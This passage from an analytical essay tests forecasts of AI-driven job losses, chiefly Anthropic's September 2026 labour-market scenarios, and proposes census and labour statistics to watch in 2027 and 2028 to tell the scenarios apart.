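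Amodei's statement passes few of these checks. Unlike Hinton's latest prediction, it names an official statistic and has a final date, but nobody can examine how Amodei arrived at it. One number in the interview can be checked for consistency. Axios wrote that his proposed 3 percent tax on AI revenue could raise trillions of dollars. To raise $1 trillion in a single year, AI companies would need sales of about $33 trillion, more than the US economy produced in 2025. Even raising it over ten years would require average sales of more than $3 trillion a year.

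Anthropic's pitch to investors put its potential market at a similar figure, $30 trillion, which can be checked against the September model. In the extreme scenario, AI takes over work worth about 11 percent of a $44.4 trillion US economy, or just under $5 trillion a year. If every other country automated as much, the worldwide total would be a little under $20 trillion, and chip makers, power companies and rival developers would all take a share. Anthropic's estimate is therefore about 50 percent higher than its own most extreme scenario supports. The company could also lose business to specialized models built on cheaper open-source systems, as the venture capitalist Alex Brunicki points out in Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026).

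The model does much better on openness. Korinek and colleagues list the 44 equations they solve for each month and give a source or reason for every input. An outsider can repeat the calculation with different numbers, and the Anthropic website lets people without training in economics change the main inputs. Readers can therefore trace the 11.9 percent to a few extreme inputs, which nobody can do with Amodei's figures.

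The outside economists were also well chosen. They include Daron Acemoglu, whose estimates of AI's effect on growth are among the lowest, and David Autor, who has studied displaced workers for decades. Their comments changed the model in at least two ways. Several pointed out that AI could raise the returns to capital, and several that pay in exposed and unexposed occupations could diverge. The scenarios now include both effects. Other objections remain unresolved. Reviewers noted that the model does not follow individual workers, omits the demand created by building data centers, and may underestimate how much AI speeds up technical progress.

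Even so, a list of commenters is weaker evidence than peer review, which can end in rejection. Anthropic selected the commenters, "external reviewers were not asked to endorse our conclusions," and readers cannot see which of them would have rejected the paper.

Anthropic's own data supply two important inputs, the share of tasks AI affects today and the share of AI use that replaces workers. Readers can see totals but not the underlying conversations, so they have to trust how the company sorted them. This is a limited problem for the 2030 projections, because the usage data set where the scenarios start in mid-2026, while the values for 2030 are assumptions. If Claude's logs had shown a share of 7 or 20 percent today instead of 14, the extreme scenario would still assume 50 percent in 2030 and still show more than a fifth of office jobs eliminated. The usage data will matter more in 2027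 and 2028, when Anthropic can update them and readers will want to know which scenario they fit.

The lack of probabilities is the more serious weakness. Without them, no outcome can be evidence against the three scenarios as a set, because almost any unemployment rate between 4 and 12 percent in 2030 would fall among them. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of the American adults it surveyed hold views in line with the extreme scenario, but this does not mean the scenario has a one-in-ten chance of happening. Only 3,259 of the 10,980 respondents answered all the questions needed to calculate an outcome. Independent economists' probabilities for rapid AI progress are a better substitute, though the economists were considering a different set of abilities. Korinek and colleagues were honest to leave out probabilities, since they had no good basis for them, but readers therefore cannot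 use the model to judge how worried to be, which is what most of them want to know.

McCrory's essay is the easiest of the three to check and the least informative about 2030. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026) summarizes his evidence. Layoffs were at pre-pandemic levels, and workers were changing occupation no faster than before. Labor productivity had grown by 2.0 percent a year since early 2022, up from 1.6 percent before the pandemic. He estimates that quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, at least a 400-fold increase in two years. This growth had no visible effect on unemployment, which supports his view that the number of capable machines is not what limits job losses.

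McCrory's argument about experienced users is weaker. People who have used Claude for six months are more likely to treat it as a partner in thinking and to succeed with it, and he argues that experience would make no such difference if AI could do the work well enough by itself. But people who failed with Claude early on are more likely to have stopped using it, so the experienced users may have been better at it from the start. Even if practice does help, the finding is about 2026 models, and the record of capability forecasts is a reason for caution about how long it will hold.

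Scoring his forecast requires defining "noticeably." A reasonable threshold would be a rise of one percentage point from June 2026, to 5.2 percent, with unemployment rising more in exposed occupations than elsewhere. He will probably be right, but that would do little to rule out the extreme scenario because it starts so slowly.

### What to measure in 2027 and 2028

Korinek and colleagues tabulate results only for 2030 and plot earlier years as curves, but their equations also give values for those years. The table in this section shows where each scenario would be in mid-2028. The unemployment figures are upper limits because they are based on the assumption that nobody who loses an office job finds other work.

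| Measure | Mid-2026 | Modest, mid-2028 | Substantial, mid-2028 | Extreme, mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 14% | 17% | 22% | 35% |
| Adoption: share of those tasks' instances done with AI | 10% | 15% | 24% | 33% |
| Share of workers in cognitive occupations | 62.4% | 62.3% | 61.5% | 58.3% |
| Most that AI could have added to unemployment | 0 | 0.1 points | 0.9 points | 4.0 points |
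| Fall in the labor share since mid-2026 | 0 | 0.2 points | 1.3 points | 5 points |
| Growth of total factor productivity over the past year | about 1% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 3.7% |

The measure in the first row will separate the scenarios earliest. By mid-2027, the share of tasks AI affects should be about 16 percent in the modest scenario, 18 percent in the substantial scenario and 24 percent in the extreme scenario. The modest scenario reaches only 20 percent in 2030, so a reading above 20 percent in 2027 would put AI well ahead of it. Anthropic calculates this measure from its own usage data, so a change in who uses Claude could move it even if the economy stayed the same. Other developers would have to publish comparable figures before anyone could rely on it.

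Census Bureau surveys independently measure adoption. Korinek and colleagues set adoption at 10 percent when about 18 percent of firms used AI. If the two rise in proportion, the share of firms using AI by mid-2028 would be about 27 percent on the modest path, 43 percent on the substantial path and 59 percent on the extreme one. At the pace firms expected in early 2026, it would be about 38 percent. The proportion could change because a firm that already uses AI can use it for much more work, so the surveys also need to measure how many tasks AI does and how often.

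The next figure to check is the share of Americans in cognitive occupations, which has stayed close to 62 percent for a decade. The three scenarios' figures for mid-2027 are within about a point of one another, too close for a monthly survey to separate. In the extreme scenario, the share falls to 58.3 percent by mid-2028, a drop of about four points in two years. A share still above 61 percent then would be strong evidence against that scenario, but it would not distinguish the modest scenario from the substantial one.

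Comparing the unemployment rate of workers from cognitive occupations with that of everyone else may be the most useful single test, because it also helps avoid mistaking the effects of a recession for those of AI. In normal times, the rates are 2.9 percent for cognitive workers and 5.4 percent for everyone else. A recession raises both. In the extreme scenario, the rate for cognitive workers climbs and probably overtakes the other by mid-2028, while the rate for everyone else falls because employers outside offices are short of staff. In the substantial scenario, the rate for cognitive workers is still slightly lower in 2030. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes unemployment by occupation every month, so anyone can run this test without Anthropic's data.

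Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison of exposed and unexposed workers can detect a difference of about one percentage point. In the extreme scenario, office unemployment could have risen by up to 1.8 points by mid-2027, which the comparison might just detect, and by up to 6 points a year later, which it would almost certainly detect. In the substantial scenario, the rise would be at most about 1.5 points by mid-2028. Finding no difference in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence against either scenario, but finding none in late 2028 would be strong evidence against the extreme one.

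How quickly displaced people find work is harder to track than the number of jobs lost, but matters as much. In their survey, Korinek and colleagues converted the time a worker needs to find a job in a new occupation into the model's search penalty. By the same rule, finding one takes about 3 months in the modest scenario, 6 in the substantial one and 13 in the extreme one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics is due to survey displaced workers again in January 2028. If only about one-third are back at work, compared with two-thirds in 2024, and the losses are concentrated among office workers, the results would match the extreme scenario.

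The labor share and productivity provide supporting evidence. A 5-point fall in the labor share in two years would exceed the decline of the previous four decades. Productivity growth of 3.7 percent would be exceptional outside a recovery from recession, but growth of 1.6 percent would be within the normal year-to-year variation. Strong productivity growth could also occur without job losses, since AI's gain on each task has little effect on how many workers employers need.

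The model has no threshold for young people, although harm would probably appear among them first. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured for workers aged 22 to 25 widened from about 15 percent to 19 percent in eleven months. At that pace, it would be near 28 percent by mid-2028. A similar gap among workers in their thirties would be a more serious sign, because it would mean employers had gone from not hiring beginners to needing fewer experienced people.

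Some of the damage may never show up in the unemployment rate, so each of these readings should be read alongside the share of all adults who have a job, which was 59.3 percent in November 2026. Lee notes that fewer people answer government surveys than they used to and that results appear late, while private data may cover an unrepresentative group. Anthropic wants a small government unit to track AI's effects sector by sector, which would help if the unit also published its thresholds in advance.

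Anthropic plans to revise the model as evidence comes in. That is good practice, but a version that starts from 2028 data will automatically match that data. Readers who want to judge the September 2026 scenarios will have to compare the new data with the original curves.
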